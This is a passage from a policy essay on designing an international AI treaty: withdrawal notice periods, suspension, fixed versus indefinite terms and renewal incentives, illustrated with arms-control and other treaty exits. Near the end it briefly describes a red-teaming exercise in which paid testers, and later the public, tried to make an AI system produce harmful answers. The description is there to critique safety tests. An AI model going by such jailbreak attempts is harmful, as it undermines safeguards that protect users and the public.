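An AI treaty should also require an emergency meeting of its members within a set time, perhaps seven days. If the meeting is automatic, nobody has to request it and nobody can block it. The inspection agency could use it to report on the departing state's chips and any unexplained gaps in its records, and the state could answer questions about its reasons for leaving. The risk is that the members talk and then do nothing, roughly as the Council did in 1993.

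To do more than talk, the members must be able to make decisions without the departing state's consent. Under a consensus rule, that state could prevent the others from preparing for its exit. A treaty with thirty members could instead let the remaining twenty-nine decide by a two-thirds majority, which would be twenty votes. They might order extra inspections of one another, stop selling chips to the departing state or temporarily relax some of their own limits.

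The United States and China would each worry that if it gave notice, the other and its partners might use the vote to punish it. The rule would be easier to accept if it covered only the remaining members' own duties and their trade with the departing state, and gave them no power to declare the exit invalid. The departing state should also get its vote back if it cancels its notice, which would give it another reason to cancel.

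## What do states do between giving notice and leaving?

Most states that give notice leave when the notice period ends. In the cases below, the notice period changed the outcome mainly when a court or a new government in the departing country reversed the decision. Other members rarely persuaded a state to stay, and a notice period did little to keep a state to its obligations if it claimed the right to suspend them immediately.

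The thirteen notices in the table are prominent cases, not a representative sample, so the share of states that changed their minds is weak evidence of how often states do so in general. The table also leaves out disputes that governments settled before anyone sent a notice, and none of the notices came from China.

| State and treaty | Notice | Exit | What happened in between |
|---|---|---|---|
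| United States, International Labour Organization (ILO) | November 1975 | November 1977 | The United States pressed for reforms |
| South Africa, International Criminal Court (ICC) | 19 October 2016 | Revoked 7 March 2017 | A court ruled the notice unconstitutional |
| Burundi, ICC | 27 October 2016 | 27 October 2017 | ICC judges authorized an investigation |
| The Gambia, ICC | 10 November 2016 | Revoked 10 February 2017 | A new president took office |
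| United States, INF Treaty | 2 February 2019 | 2 August 2019 | Both sides suspended their duties |
| United States, Paris Agreement | 4 November 2019 | 4 November 2020 | The United States held a presidential election |
| United States, Open Skies | 22 May 2020 | 22 November 2020 | The members met without changing the decision |
| United States, Paris Agreement again | 27 January 2025 | 27 January 2026 | No reversal |
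| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, Ottawa convention | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Lithuania planned to make mines |
| Finland, Ottawa convention | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 | Finland planned to buy and make mines |
| Poland, Ottawa convention | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 | Poland planned to make mines |

### Revoked notices at the International Criminal Court

The ICC tries people for genocide, war crimes and similar offences, and its members must arrest anyone it has indicted. In 2015 Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, visited South Africa while under indictment. The South African government did not arrest him, because it believed a sitting head of state had immunity. In October 2016 South Africa gave the required year's notice that it would leave the court, to escape what it called conflicting legal obligations.

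An opposition party in South Africa sued over the government's notice of withdrawal from a treaty. Under the country's constitution, a treaty binds South Africa only after both houses of parliament approve it. In February 2017, the High Court held that the government also needed parliament's approval before giving notice. The government revoked the notice in March, seven months before the withdrawal would have taken effect. *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit* (Helfer, 2019) cites both the ruling and the constitutional provision.

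President Yahya Jammeh's government gave notice of The Gambia's withdrawal in November 2016. Jammeh lost the presidential election the following month, and his successor, Adama Barrow, revoked the notice in February 2017.

The one-year notice period made both reversals possible. Under the NPT's three-month period, South Africa would have left in January 2017, before the court ruled, and The Gambia's exit would have taken effect on the day it revoked its notice. Either country could have rejoined later, but an AI treaty might not survive such a gap, because inspectors would lose track of the country's chips while it was outside the treaty.

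Burundi gave notice in the same autumn. It had no change of government or court ruling against withdrawal, and it left on schedule. Two days before it left, ICC judges authorized an investigation into crimes committed in Burundi while it was a member, which the court could continue after the exit. An AI inspection agency could similarly use the notice period to complete its records of a departing state's chips and settle any open questions about past training runs.

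### The Paris Agreement and the American calendar

President Trump announced the American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement on 1 June 2017, but the waiting period prevented him from giving formal notice until 4 November 2019. He gave notice that day, and the exit took effect a year later, one day after the presidential election. Joe Biden, who had promised to rejoin on his first day in office, won the election. Huikuri and Shim calculate that the United States was outside the agreement for only 107 days and conclude that the exit terms "essentially muted the real impact" of the withdrawal.

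In June 2017, Trump announced that the United States would stop implementing the Paris Agreement that same day, although it was still a member. The agreement lets each country set its own emissions target and does not penalize a country for missing it, so a government could legally remain a member while abandoning the policies needed to meet its target.

Trump could also have taken the US out of the Paris Agreement faster by leaving the 1992 UN climate convention, because leaving the convention counts as leaving the agreement. The convention's own waiting period had ended long before, so if he had given notice in June 2017, the US could have been out of both by June 2018. He chose not to, but an AI treaty attached to a broader agreement could have the same loophole, and another president might use it.

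When Trump ordered a new withdrawal on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, the waiting period that had caused much of the earlier delay no longer applied. The United States was therefore out just over a year later, almost three years before a successor could take office.

A year's notice gives American voters only a limited chance to reverse a withdrawal, because a president's notice can still be pending when a successor takes office only if it was given in the last year of the four-year term. China has no comparable elections, so a notice period long enough to include an American election would do more to protect China from an American exit than to protect the United States from a Chinese one.

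### Bargaining over the ILO

The best-known attempt to use a notice period as leverage is the American withdrawal from the International Labour Organization (ILO), which sets international labour standards. In November 1975 the United States gave the required two years' notice, complaining, among other things, that the organization had become too political.

The United States left the ILO in November 1977 and returned in February 1980, after the organization had made changes that Washington wanted. Helfer's 2012 chapter correctly reports the departure and return, but his 2019 lecture says that the ILO changed its policies before the two-year notice period ended, partly because of the threat to withdraw, and that the United States remained a member.

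This makes the case weaker evidence for long notice than it might seem. The ILO stood to lose about a quarter of its budget and had two years to prevent it, but its members did not offer enough to keep the United States in. The threat to leave worked only after the United States had left. The ILO was able to wait 27 months for a member to come back, but an AI treaty probably could not wait that long, because a major power outside it could use that time to build the system the treaty was meant to prevent.

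Talks during a notice period can still succeed. In 1993, for example, North Korea suspended its notice a day before it would have left the NPT, though the suspension was temporary.

### Open Skies: six months with little to negotiate

On 21 May 2020 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo announced that the United States would leave the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed its members to fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. He accused Russia of violating the treaty and said the United States might stay if Russia returned to full compliance.

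The American Journal of International Law's *United States Gives Notice of Withdrawal from Treaty on Open Skies* (2020) gives several reasons to doubt that this was a real offer. White House aides said a change of mind was unlikely. Russia had already made some concessions that spring, including allowing a flight near Kaliningrad, a Russian territory on the Baltic where it had restricted flights. Other American complaints concerned Russia's claims about Crimea and two breakaway regions of Georgia, and those disputes were not going to be settled in six months.

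Twelve European governments expressed regret at the US decision to withdraw, although they shared some of the American concerns. The members held the required conference by video on 6 July. According to the official summary, the "extensive discussions" produced "a broad range of views". The United States left on schedule that November.

The notice period was more useful for preparation. American officials told Congress that they were consulting allies about the risks of staying in the treaty and about supplying them with images to replace those from American flights. Russia wanted assurances that the remaining members would not pass their own images to the United States. It did not get these assurances and left the treaty in December 2021.

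### Who within a government can give notice?

The Open Skies withdrawal also set off a dispute in Washington about who controls the decision to leave. A 2019 law required the Secretaries of State and Defense to notify Congress at least 120 days before the United States gave the other treaty members notice. The secretaries had to confirm that leaving was in the interest of national security and that they had consulted the other members.

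The two secretaries wrote to Congress on 22 May 2020, the day the United States gave notice. They made both confirmations but said that waiting another 120 days would harm national security. They relied on advice from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions the rest of the executive branch treats as binding. The office's *Congressionally Mandated Notice Period for Withdrawing from the Open Skies Treaty* (2020) argues that Congress cannot make the president wait, because the Constitution makes the president responsible for carrying out treaties and speaking to foreign governments, and using a treaty's exit clause is part of both tasks.

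If the secretaries had notified Congress on 22 May and then waited the 120 days, the United States could have given notice on 19 September at the earliest and left on 19 March 2021. Biden, who became president that January, would have had two months to revoke the notice.

Whether Congress has power over treaty withdrawal remains an open legal question. The Congressional Research Service's *OLC* (2021) notes that no court has held that Congress lacks this power. It also questions whether delaying a diplomatic message is the same as forcing the president to say something. History only partly supports the president. The Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026) explains that Congress and the president usually shared the power to end treaties in the nineteenth century. In the twentieth, presidents usually acted alone, but the executive branch apparently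 did not claim until 2020 that Congress had no say.

Congress went further in 2023, when it barred the president from withdrawing from the treaty that created NATO without the Senate's consent or an act of Congress. The law also covers suspension, which a president could otherwise use to get around the ban. It is the first American law to prohibit a president from withdrawing from a treaty unilaterally. It would be hard to enforce, because a court would hear a challenge only from someone who could show a specific personal injury, and past challengers, including members of Congress, have often failed that test.

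Other countries give legislatures a clearer role. Helfer notes that Moldova's parliament must approve every treaty exit and that Estonia's must approve some, including exits from treaties that impose military obligations. In 2017 the British Supreme Court ruled that the government needed Parliament's authority before giving notice to leave the European Union.

These domestic rules create an awkward problem for a treaty's other members. Under the Vienna Convention, they can accept a notice signed by a head of state, head of government or foreign minister without asking for proof of authority. According to a commentary cited by Helfer, questioning another state's internal procedures would normally count as interference. So if an American president gave notice under an AI treaty in defiance of Congress, China would probably treat it as valid and start preparing for the withdrawal while American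 courts considered whether the president had the power to send it.

Drafters could reduce this uncertainty by having each state declare, when it joins, which domestic approvals it needs to leave. A notice would then be valid only if it included proof of those approvals. But this would restrain the two main members unequally. The United States might require a Senate vote that a president could easily lose, whereas China's leaders could get their legislature's approval almost automatically.

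### Leaving the Ottawa convention before a war

The largest recent set of withdrawals was from the Ottawa landmine convention. On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland said they would recommend leaving (Liang, 2025, *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty*). They cited the growing threat from Russia, which never joined the ban. Finland followed, and all five gave notice that summer. Poland was the last to leave, in February 2026. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) counts 162 remaining members.

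The other members of the Mine Ban Treaty tried to change the minds of the five states that were leaving, or at least criticized them. At their annual meeting in Geneva in December 2025, many delegations objected to the withdrawals, but the final report expressed only "regret". *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this wording was too weak. None of the five states reversed its decision.

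Finland, Lithuania and Poland spent some of the notice period preparing to make mines once they were out. Brussels Signal (2025) reported that Lithuania would begin production in early 2026, in cooperation with Finland. Finland scheduled negotiations with domestic arms companies for the same period, according to Militarnyi's *Finland to Begin Purchasing and Manufacturing Anti-Personnel Mines in 2026*. By October 2026 Finland planned to acquire a million mines, a plan that Overton (2026), in *Finland’s plan to acquire one million landmines*, condemned as a danger to civilians.

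These states appear to have timed production to begin after their duties ended, so the notice period worked as the drafters intended. But it also gave them time to plan. Under an AI treaty, a departing state could use its notice period to choose a design for a forbidden system, recruit researchers and prepare training data. Unless the treaty prohibited such work, the state could start training on the day it left and finish much sooner than it could have without that preparation.

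The convention's wartime rule, which keeps a state at war bound until the conflict ends, resembles one in the 1949 Geneva Conventions on the treatment of war victims. It holds states to limits on how they fight when they have the strongest motive to drop them.

The rule may also have encouraged the five states to leave early. In *Legality and Reality* (2026), published by the Estonian think tank ICDS, Théa Delval and Luca Rogers argue that the states left while they still could, after seeing that Ukraine could not. Had Russia attacked Estonia in November 2025, Estonia would have been bound by the ban throughout the war. The governments themselves emphasized the Russian threat, but Delval and Rogers's interpretation makes sense, because a state that expects to lose its exit right in an emergency has a reason to use it beforehand.

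An AI treaty with a similar rule, perhaps one that blocked exit during a military crisis between members, could have the same effect. A government that saw relations with a rival worsening might give notice before a crisis began, and the rival would see the notice as a further sign of hostility.

### Ukraine's suspension

Ukraine joined the Ottawa convention in 2005 and could not leave it during its war with Russia. Instead, its parliament voted on 15 July 2025 to suspend the convention, with 299 of the 334 members present in favour. The United Nations' *Ukraine* (2025) reproduces the notification, which Ukraine sent on 18 July. Ukraine dated the suspension from 17 July, so the other members had no advance notice. Its neighbours, which were at peace, had to wait six months after giving notice before they could leave.

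Ukraine invoked the Vienna Convention's rule on fundamental changes of circumstances to justify suspending the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines. Two lawyers from its defence ministry, Inna Zavorotko and Oleksii Plotnikov, defend the decision in the Lieber Institute's *Tentative Remarks on Ukraine’s Suspension of the Ottawa Convention* (2025). They accept that an ordinary war would not be enough, because the ban was meant to apply during wars. They point to the failure of the security assurances Ukraine received in 1994 and to what Ukraine says is a Russian intention to destroy it as a nation. They also argue that suspension is milder than withdrawal, because Ukraine intends to resume its duties once the threat ends.

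Human Rights Watch (2025) replies that the rule on changed circumstances does not apply during armed conflict. That seems too simple, since the Vienna Convention does not settle how war affects treaties. Delval and Rogers object more convincingly that the mine ban exists to restrain states in wartime, so war can hardly count as an unforeseen change. Procedure is also a problem, because a state that relies on this rule must notify the other members and give them at least three months to object, except in cases of special urgency. Ukraine could plausibly claim urgency, but its neighbours' withdrawals show that they also considered the threat urgent, and they still waited.

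Norway, Belgium, Austria, Switzerland, New Zealand and Colombia were among the states that formally objected to Ukraine's claimed suspension of the mine ban convention, according to NPA's *States Parties Affirm*. In December 2025 the members declared that the convention does not allow suspension. But Zavorotko and Plotnikov point out that the members' meeting has no power to rule on violations, and no other body seems able to hear the case. Ukraine had reported a stockpile of 3.36 million mines in 2020, so it did not have to produce any before acting on the claimed suspension.

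Many governments sympathized with Ukraine's reasons, which makes it a hard case for advocates of strict rules. But a state could also suspend an AI treaty for much worse reasons. If it already had enough chips for a forbidden training run, it could announce a suspension and begin the run that day.

### Suspension in American and Russian arms control

The United States combined suspension with withdrawal when it left the INF Treaty in 2019. It had for years accused Russia of developing a missile, the 9M729, with a range the treaty prohibited. In December 2018 Secretary of State Pompeo gave Russia 60 days to return to compliance. Russia displayed the missile and denied that it violated the treaty. On 2 February 2019 the United States gave six months' notice and immediately suspended its treaty obligations, citing Russia's breach. Russia announced its suspension the same day.

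The treaty therefore remained in force until August without restraining either side. The United States said it would stay if Russia destroyed the missiles, but Russia did not. In March the Pentagon announced it would start making parts for ground-launched missiles, work that the treaty had prohibited until February. The notice period still gave the two governments time to talk, but it did not protect either from the other's weapons.

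If Russia had violated the treaty, as NATO also concluded, the American suspension was probably lawful, because a state may suspend a bilateral treaty that the other side has seriously breached. The same right could defeat a notice period in an AI treaty. A state that gave notice because it believed a rival was cheating could also claim the right to suspend its duties at once, and the rival would probably deny the charge and suspend its own.

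Russia showed that a state can suspend a treaty without giving notice of withdrawal. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, required three months' notice to leave and had no clause on suspension. On 21 February 2023, President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending it. Russia said it would keep to the limits on warheads and launchers, but it refused to resume inspections and stopped exchanging data. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and responded by withholding much of its own data and many of its notifications. The treaty stayed in this condition until it expired in February 2026.

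Russia had thus removed most of the means of checking compliance while remaining a member. It never had to start a three-month notice period or explain which extraordinary events had jeopardized its supreme interests. It could also choose when, or whether, to resume.

Suspending inspections could be even more harmful to an AI treaty than to a nuclear one. When inspections stop, satellites can still count missile silos and submarines, though not the warheads on each missile. A training run inside an existing data centre would be much harder to detect from outside. A state could promise to respect the compute cap while excluding inspectors, and its rivals would have little way of knowing whether it kept the promise.

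A clause could allow suspension only in response to a violation and require inspections to continue during any suspension. If the inspection agency had to confirm the violation first, a state whose rival really was cheating would face a delay, as it would with withdrawal. Requiring inspections to continue seems easier to justify, because a state that is telling the truth about its rival loses little by letting others see its own chips.

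### How much could rivals rely on a notice period?

A notice period gives governments time to reconsider, but how useful that is depends on why a state wants to leave. An inspection might quickly satisfy a state that suspects a rival of cheating. If a state is leaving because it expects to build superintelligence first, the others cannot offer what it wants, and more months of talks would probably change little unless its government changed.

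Rivals can use the notice period to prepare, whatever the state's reason for leaving. They could secure their most important computer systems, stop selling chips to the departing state and agree on how they would respond to a forbidden training run. But the departing state would see these measures, and if it concluded that the others were also preparing to race, it might have less reason to revoke its notice. The members could lower that risk by telling it which measures they would reverse if it stayed.

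A notice period cannot force a state to keep complying until it leaves. The state has already said it no longer wants the treaty, and the other members can do no more than threaten consequences for breaching it early, so they should pay more attention to inspections than to the exit date. Full access for inspectors six months into a year's notice is good evidence that the other members still have the remaining six months to prepare. If the state has shut inspectors out, its rivals should assume that it may already have begun the work the treaty prohibits.

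## Should an AI treaty run indefinitely or expire on a set date?

A treaty's duration matters most when its members cannot agree on what to do next. If the treaty expires unless they renew it, one reluctant government can end it by doing nothing, whereas leaving an indefinite treaty requires that government to announce its withdrawal. An indefinite treaty looks safer for AI, although it is harder to negotiate and could keep limits in place after they have stopped being useful.

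Drafters can choose from four main designs, and can add an early withdrawal clause to any of them.

| Design | Example | What happens if the members do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Indefinite duration with regular reviews | MIRI draft | The treaty continues |
| Fixed term that lapses unless renewed | New START | The treaty ends |
| Fixed term that continues unless ended | Washington Naval Treaty | The treaty continues |
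| Trial term, then a decision on permanence | NPT | Unclear, because the text requires a decision |

### Why states like end dates

About two-thirds of the 146 treaties in the random sample mentioned earlier had a finite duration, though most of the well-known arms treaties have no end date. Koremenos (2016) remarks in *The Continent of International Law* that using finite durations seems to contradict a common view in international relations, that states make their promises credible by limiting their own future choices.

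Koremenos argues that states limit a treaty's duration because they do not know how it will work out for them. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005) treats a finite term as insurance, which states should want more when they face more uncertainty and dislike risk more. In the model in *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos 2001), states are unsure how an agreement will divide the gains between them, so they sign for a limited time, learn who benefits, and then renegotiate.

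Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Neither government could know in advance whether a compute cap would preserve that lead or erase it. After five years they would have a much better idea, and the one that had done worse could ask for better terms.

Koremenos also explains that a short term is worth less when outcomes vary for reasons unrelated to the agreement ("noise" in the model), because states then learn little from experience. If Chinese companies closed the gap during the treaty, the cause might be the cap, a new chip factory or a recession in the United States. Five years under a cap also would not show the members whether superintelligence is dangerous, since the cap exists to stop anyone from finding out by building it. They would have to learn that from safety research.

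An agreement can also break up as its members learn who benefits from it. Bowen, Lammert and Levkun (2025), in *Dynamics of Risky Agreements*, model a deal that favours one of two sides. Neither side knows at first which one it favours, and either can leave at any time. A side that becomes convinced it is the loser has a reason to leave, even if the two together would gain by continuing. Under an AI treaty, a renewal date would give that side a convenient moment to leave.

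Other factors may also explain why end dates are common. *Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* argues that the legal and institutional setting in which states negotiate also significantly affects the duration they choose. If so, the popularity of finite terms is weaker evidence that governments choose them to give themselves time to learn.

A more practical advantage of an expiry date is faster negotiation. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) found that agreements without a finite term took twice as long to negotiate as short-term agreements. States apparently bargain harder over terms that will bind them for longer. Difficult subjects might cause both slow talks and permanent treaties, so the end date may not explain the whole difference. But AI developers would keep working during the negotiations, so a five-year treaty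 signed after one year of talks could be worth more than a permanent one signed after two.

### The NPT's trial period

The NPT is Koremenos's main case. The American and Soviet drafts of 1967 had no end date, and several countries without nuclear weapons, including Italy and West Germany, were reluctant to renounce them permanently. The final text set a term of 25 years from 1970, after which a conference would decide, by a majority of the members, whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. In 1995 the members made the treaty permanent.

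Two details of this clause would be worth copying. First, a majority could decide on the extension, so no single government could block it, whereas the NPT's review conferences work by consensus and have repeatedly failed to reach agreement. Second, members could decide only how long to extend the treaty, not whether to let it end, so a state that wanted to leave had to use the withdrawal clause and give its reasons.

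Countries without nuclear weapons lost bargaining power when the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) was made permanent in 1995. Until then, they could threaten to support only a short extension, and they used this threat to get promises from the nuclear powers, including one to finish negotiating a nuclear test ban by 1996. Negotiators met that deadline, but the test ban treaty has never taken effect, and the countries that wanted it can no longer threaten to withhold an extension of the NPT. A country with no advanced AI industry might therefore prefer an AI treaty that must be renewed periodically, so that the United States and China would have to keep earning its support.

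A trial period for an AI treaty would have to be much shorter than 25 years, because nobody in 2026 can predict which training methods a compute cap would need to cover in 2051.

### How New START ended

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed launchers each. It had an initial term of ten years and allowed one extension of up to five years. The two governments extended it by the full five years in 2021, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Proposes One-Year New START Extension*. By 2026 the treaty allowed no further extension, and Russia had already suspended its participation.

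In September 2025, President Putin proposed that Russia and the United States keep observing New START's limits for a year after the treaty ended. Trump said in October that this sounded "like a good idea", but said in a January interview that "if it expires, it expires", according to a Nuclear Threat Initiative fact sheet. The treaty ended on 5 February 2026 without an American response to the offer, as Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*.

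Hours later, Trump called New START "badly negotiated" and asked for a "modernized" replacement (DW, 2026). The next day, Thomas DiNanno, the senior State Department official for arms control, told a conference in Geneva that a treaty with only one nuclear power was "simply inappropriate in 2026" because several such powers now threatened the United States (RFE/RL, 2026). Trump wanted China to join the next agreement (Averre, 2026).

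New START's expiry did not set off an immediate rush to build weapons. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the United States and Russia talked. When the six months were up, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) that there was no dialogue. Gennady Gatilov, Russia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, had told RIA Novosti in July that the United States was ready to use its reserve capacity, meaning stored warheads that it could return to its missiles, but had not officially announced any increase.

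In November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and called for fewer nuclear weapons, but officials had low hopes of a major deal (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit*, 2026). The three countries now plan to discuss reducing nuclear risks (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026). As of early December 2026, nothing had replaced New START.

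Informal restraint can fill such a gap for a while. *End of New START*, from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, points out that in 1981 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to observe SALT II, a 1979 treaty that had never taken effect. The arrangement lasted about five years, until the United States abandoned the limits in 1986. But nuclear arsenals change slowly, and both countries already had more than enough weapons to deter an attack. A few months without a compute cap could matter far more if someone used that time to train a system nobody could control.

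The default rule also mattered, because New START's fixed term let its limits lapse without any action by Trump. If the treaty had continued unless one side ended it, the American failure to reply would have kept the limits in force. Trump could still have given three months' notice, and his remarks suggest that he might have, but he would have had to do it openly and name the extraordinary events that justified it.

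### Japan and the Washington Naval Treaty

The Washington Naval Treaty ended even though it was designed to continue by default. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed it in 1922 to limit the size of their battle fleets and the tonnage and guns of individual warships. Article XXIII kept it in force until 31 December 1936. After that, it would continue until two years after any signatory gave notice, and would then end for all five.

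Japan gave notice in the last days of December 1934, just in time to end the treaty on the earliest possible date. It did not have to give a reason. (Finke's appendix places the notice at the end of a 24-year period, but less than 13 years had passed since the signing.) Finke writes that several members had violated the treaty by the time Japan gave notice, some fully and some only in spirit.

All five navies then knew when the limits on new battleships would end, so Britain and Japan could prepare to build without breaking the treaty. Britain laid down two battleships, *King George V* and *Prince of Wales*, on 1 January 1937, the day after the treaty expired. Japan had begun designing its *Yamato* class before the expiry and laid down the first ship that November.

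The treaty also required the five powers to hold a conference within a year of any notice. Japan walked out of the conference, but the United States, Britain and France went on to sign the 1936 London treaty. The remaining powers could still make a new agreement even though the old one was ending for everyone, but they had to negotiate it under pressure, with Japan already preparing to build warships.

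### Should one major power's exit end an AI treaty for everyone?

A rule like Article XXIII would prevent the United States from remaining bound to a hundred smaller countries after China had left. It might discourage China from leaving, since its departure would free the United States on the same day. It would also settle whether the treaty could survive without a state whose membership was required for it to take effect.

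The drawback is that the limits on every other country would end when they were most needed. If China left, inspectors would also lose their treaty right to enter data centres in Japan, Britain and the Gulf states. The United States might then have to worry about several new competitors besides China. The rule would also let either power end the whole treaty by sending one letter, so threatening to leave would give it more leverage in any dispute.

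Some treaties end when too few members remain. Helfer cites the 1952 convention on women's political rights, which ends if its membership falls below six. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty without such a clause survives even if it has fewer members than it needed to take effect. A minimum membership would be a poor trigger for ending an AI treaty, because losing ten countries with no large data centres would matter less than losing China.

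A better rule would let the treaty continue but give every other member a right to leave on the same day as the United States or China. If China gave notice, the United States could wait until near the end of the notice period to decide whether to leave too, without claiming a separate emergency. Japan and Britain could stay in and keep inspecting each other. Scher and colleagues worry that if one country left to race toward superintelligence, others would follow, and this rule would make it easier for them to do so. But a state that felt trapped alone in the treaty would probably find a way out anyway.

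The MIRI draft would also need to give the treaty's remaining members the power to amend it if the Executive Council, which governs the treaty, has fewer than two members. The Council starts with only the United States and China, and it can amend the text by consensus. If China left before the Council had admitted anyone else, the United States could rewrite the treaty for all the remaining members on its own.

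### Finke's five years plus two

Under Finke's proposal, a new organization would spend the five-year term working out relaxation conditions, which are tests developers must pass before the cap goes up. Finke expects the cap to rise in gradual steps, and a very high cap would amount to ending the agreement. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. Governments would have to approve them, so that the organization could not impose conditions that were too lax or too strict.

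Finke's proposal is modeled on the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members were too unsure of the science to commit to specific cuts, so they agreed to do research first and restrict emissions later. Finke reverses the order because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thinned. The restrictions apply from the start, and members postpone only the decision about how to lift them.

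Starting with a fixed term seems sensible, because governments that disagree about what would make AI safe could still agree to pause AI development for five years and find out. Finke rates a plain time limit as easy to verify and well supported by precedent, but poor at tracking the real danger, since AI may still be unsafe on the chosen date. Conditions for relaxing the restrictions would address this problem if the members could agree on them.

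If members have not accepted the conditions after five years, they may extend the agreement by two years or terminate it. If they cannot agree on an extension, the agreement ends and the cap lapses. A government that wanted to race could reject every proposed condition, refuse the extension and be free of the cap. In the fifth year, this would be easier than using Finke's withdrawal clause, which requires giving notice and citing an extraordinary event.

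Finke suggests that a subset of the members could approve the conditions. This would stop a small country from blocking them, but any such group would surely include the United States and China, the two members most able to race. It would help more to keep the cap where it was if the members could not agree at the end of five years, so that a member that objected would have to withdraw. The scheme should also allow more than one extension. New START allowed only one, after which even willing governments could make only informal promises, and two years may not be enough to settle a scientific dispute that five years could not.

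### What members do as the end date approaches

A known end date lets everyone prepare for the treaty's expiry. Finke cites a planned build time of twelve months for the fastest gigawatt-scale data centre, so a state that wanted one ready when a five-year treaty expired would have to start building by the end of the fourth year. This construction would be legal if the treaty restricted only training runs.

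A careful government would start building data centres early to allow for delays, and because it would fear that a rival with a finished data centre might not wait for the treaty to expire. Starting early otherwise has little benefit, because a data centre that is ready in month 57 still can't be used for training that the treaty forbids until month 60.

A hypothetical example shows why the last months of a fixed-term treaty are dangerous. Suppose each month under the treaty is worth 2 to a state, and being the first to start a forbidden training run is worth 30. A state caught cheating loses 20 through sanctions, plus the value of the treaty's remaining months. With *m* months left, a state gains by cheating, even if caught, when 30 > 20 + 2*m*, which means when fewer than five months remain. A 60-month treaty would therefore deter cheating until month 55.

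But if both sides expect cheating from month 55, the treaty effectively ends then. The same calculation now makes cheating worthwhile from month 50, and repeating it moves the collapse back to the first month. Real governments are unlikely to reason that far ahead, and they cannot cheat before they have the computing capacity. Still, one step of this reasoning is enough to make a state build earlier. If it expects cheating from month 55, it will want its data centre ready by then and will start building in month 43 instead of month 48.

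A reasonable chance of renewal changes the result. Suppose another five-year term would be worth 120, and a state thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of getting it. With one month left, the state would lose 20 + 2 + 12 = 34 by cheating, more than the 30 it would gain. An end date therefore mainly tempts states to cheat when they see almost no chance of renewal. This fits Finke's warning, which is about developers who are confident that the agreement will not be renewed.

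The hope of renewal does much less to stop preparation that the treaty allows. If an unneeded data centre means a loss of 5 units and being without one when the treaty lapses means a loss of 40, a government should build as soon as it thinks the chance of a lapse is above about 11 per cent. Its rival would see the construction, think renewal less likely and start building too, even though both might have been willing to renew.

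### Could better rules prevent the rush?

An early vote would help somewhat. Members of a five-year treaty could decide on renewal at the end of the third year, before anyone had to start building. But if the vote failed, they would all have two years to prepare for the treaty to end. A rolling term avoids most of this problem. Members would vote each year on adding another year, so the treaty would never have less than four years left unless a vote failed. After one failure, they would still have time to settle the dispute and vote again.

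Restricting construction is of limited use because a state may not need to build anything. Both Finke's proposal and the MIRI draft would let people keep using existing AI systems. A state could therefore switch a data centre from answering customers' questions in month 59 to a forbidden training run in month 60. To prevent this, the treaty would have to limit each country's total computing capacity, which would make services slower or more expensive for ordinary users.

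Scher and colleagues considered lengthening breakout time by stopping chip production or destroying existing chips, but doubted that this was worthwhile while inspectors could track the chips and check their use. That judgment is reasonable for a treaty with no end date. Under a fixed term, however, the right to inspect would expire along with the cap, when the chips would be most dangerous.

Continuation by default is the best of these remedies because it removes the date on which the limits would lapse without any government taking responsibility for ending them. Governments would still have to prepare for a rival's notice of withdrawal, but not all for the same known date. A government could still give notice timed to the end of the first term, as happened in 1934. Drafters could reduce that risk by setting first terms of different lengths for different duties, with the longest for inspections.

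### Could an indefinite treaty outlast its reasons?

The MIRI draft has no end date, but its Executive Council would hold a review conference every three years, open to all members. Scher and colleagues chose three years rather than the five used for the NPT and the Biological Weapons Convention because AI changes quickly, and they think even three may be too long. Between conferences, the treaty's technical body could adjust details such as the compute thresholds, unless the Council vetoed the change.

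Such a treaty can still end, as Scher and colleagues point out. The World Trade Organization's rules, for example, replaced the 1947 GATT.

The more serious worry is that the treaty will not end when it should. Suppose that in 2040 most experts agree that developers can build superintelligence safely. A country that was behind in AI might still like the cap because it held back the leading country, and under the MIRI draft either the United States or China could veto an amendment. Finke expects some groups to spend money to keep the limits in place after they are unnecessary. The leading country could then either accept a pointless restriction or withdraw by claiming that its supreme interests were in danger.

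Continuing the treaty by default gives more bargaining power to whoever favors its limits, while a fixed term gives more to whoever wants to escape them. However, keeping the limits too long and ending them too early are not equally harmful. If they last three years too long, people wait three more years for better medicines and cheaper services, and many could die as a result. If they lapse three years too early, somebody may build a system that no later treaty can remove.

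Drafters could reduce the downside of waiting by putting Finke's relaxation conditions into a treaty with no end date. The cap would rise when developers met the conditions, not on a fixed schedule, and neither major power could veto an increase once it had accepted those conditions.

The treaty would then depend on choosing a good test. Finke describes one in which paid testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful answers. They often succeeded, but no one succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that used the private result to raise the cap would have raised it too soon. Small increases, with a public challenge before each one, would give members a chance to discover such a mistake while the systems were still weak enough to control.

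## How long should the notice period be if a breakout takes months?

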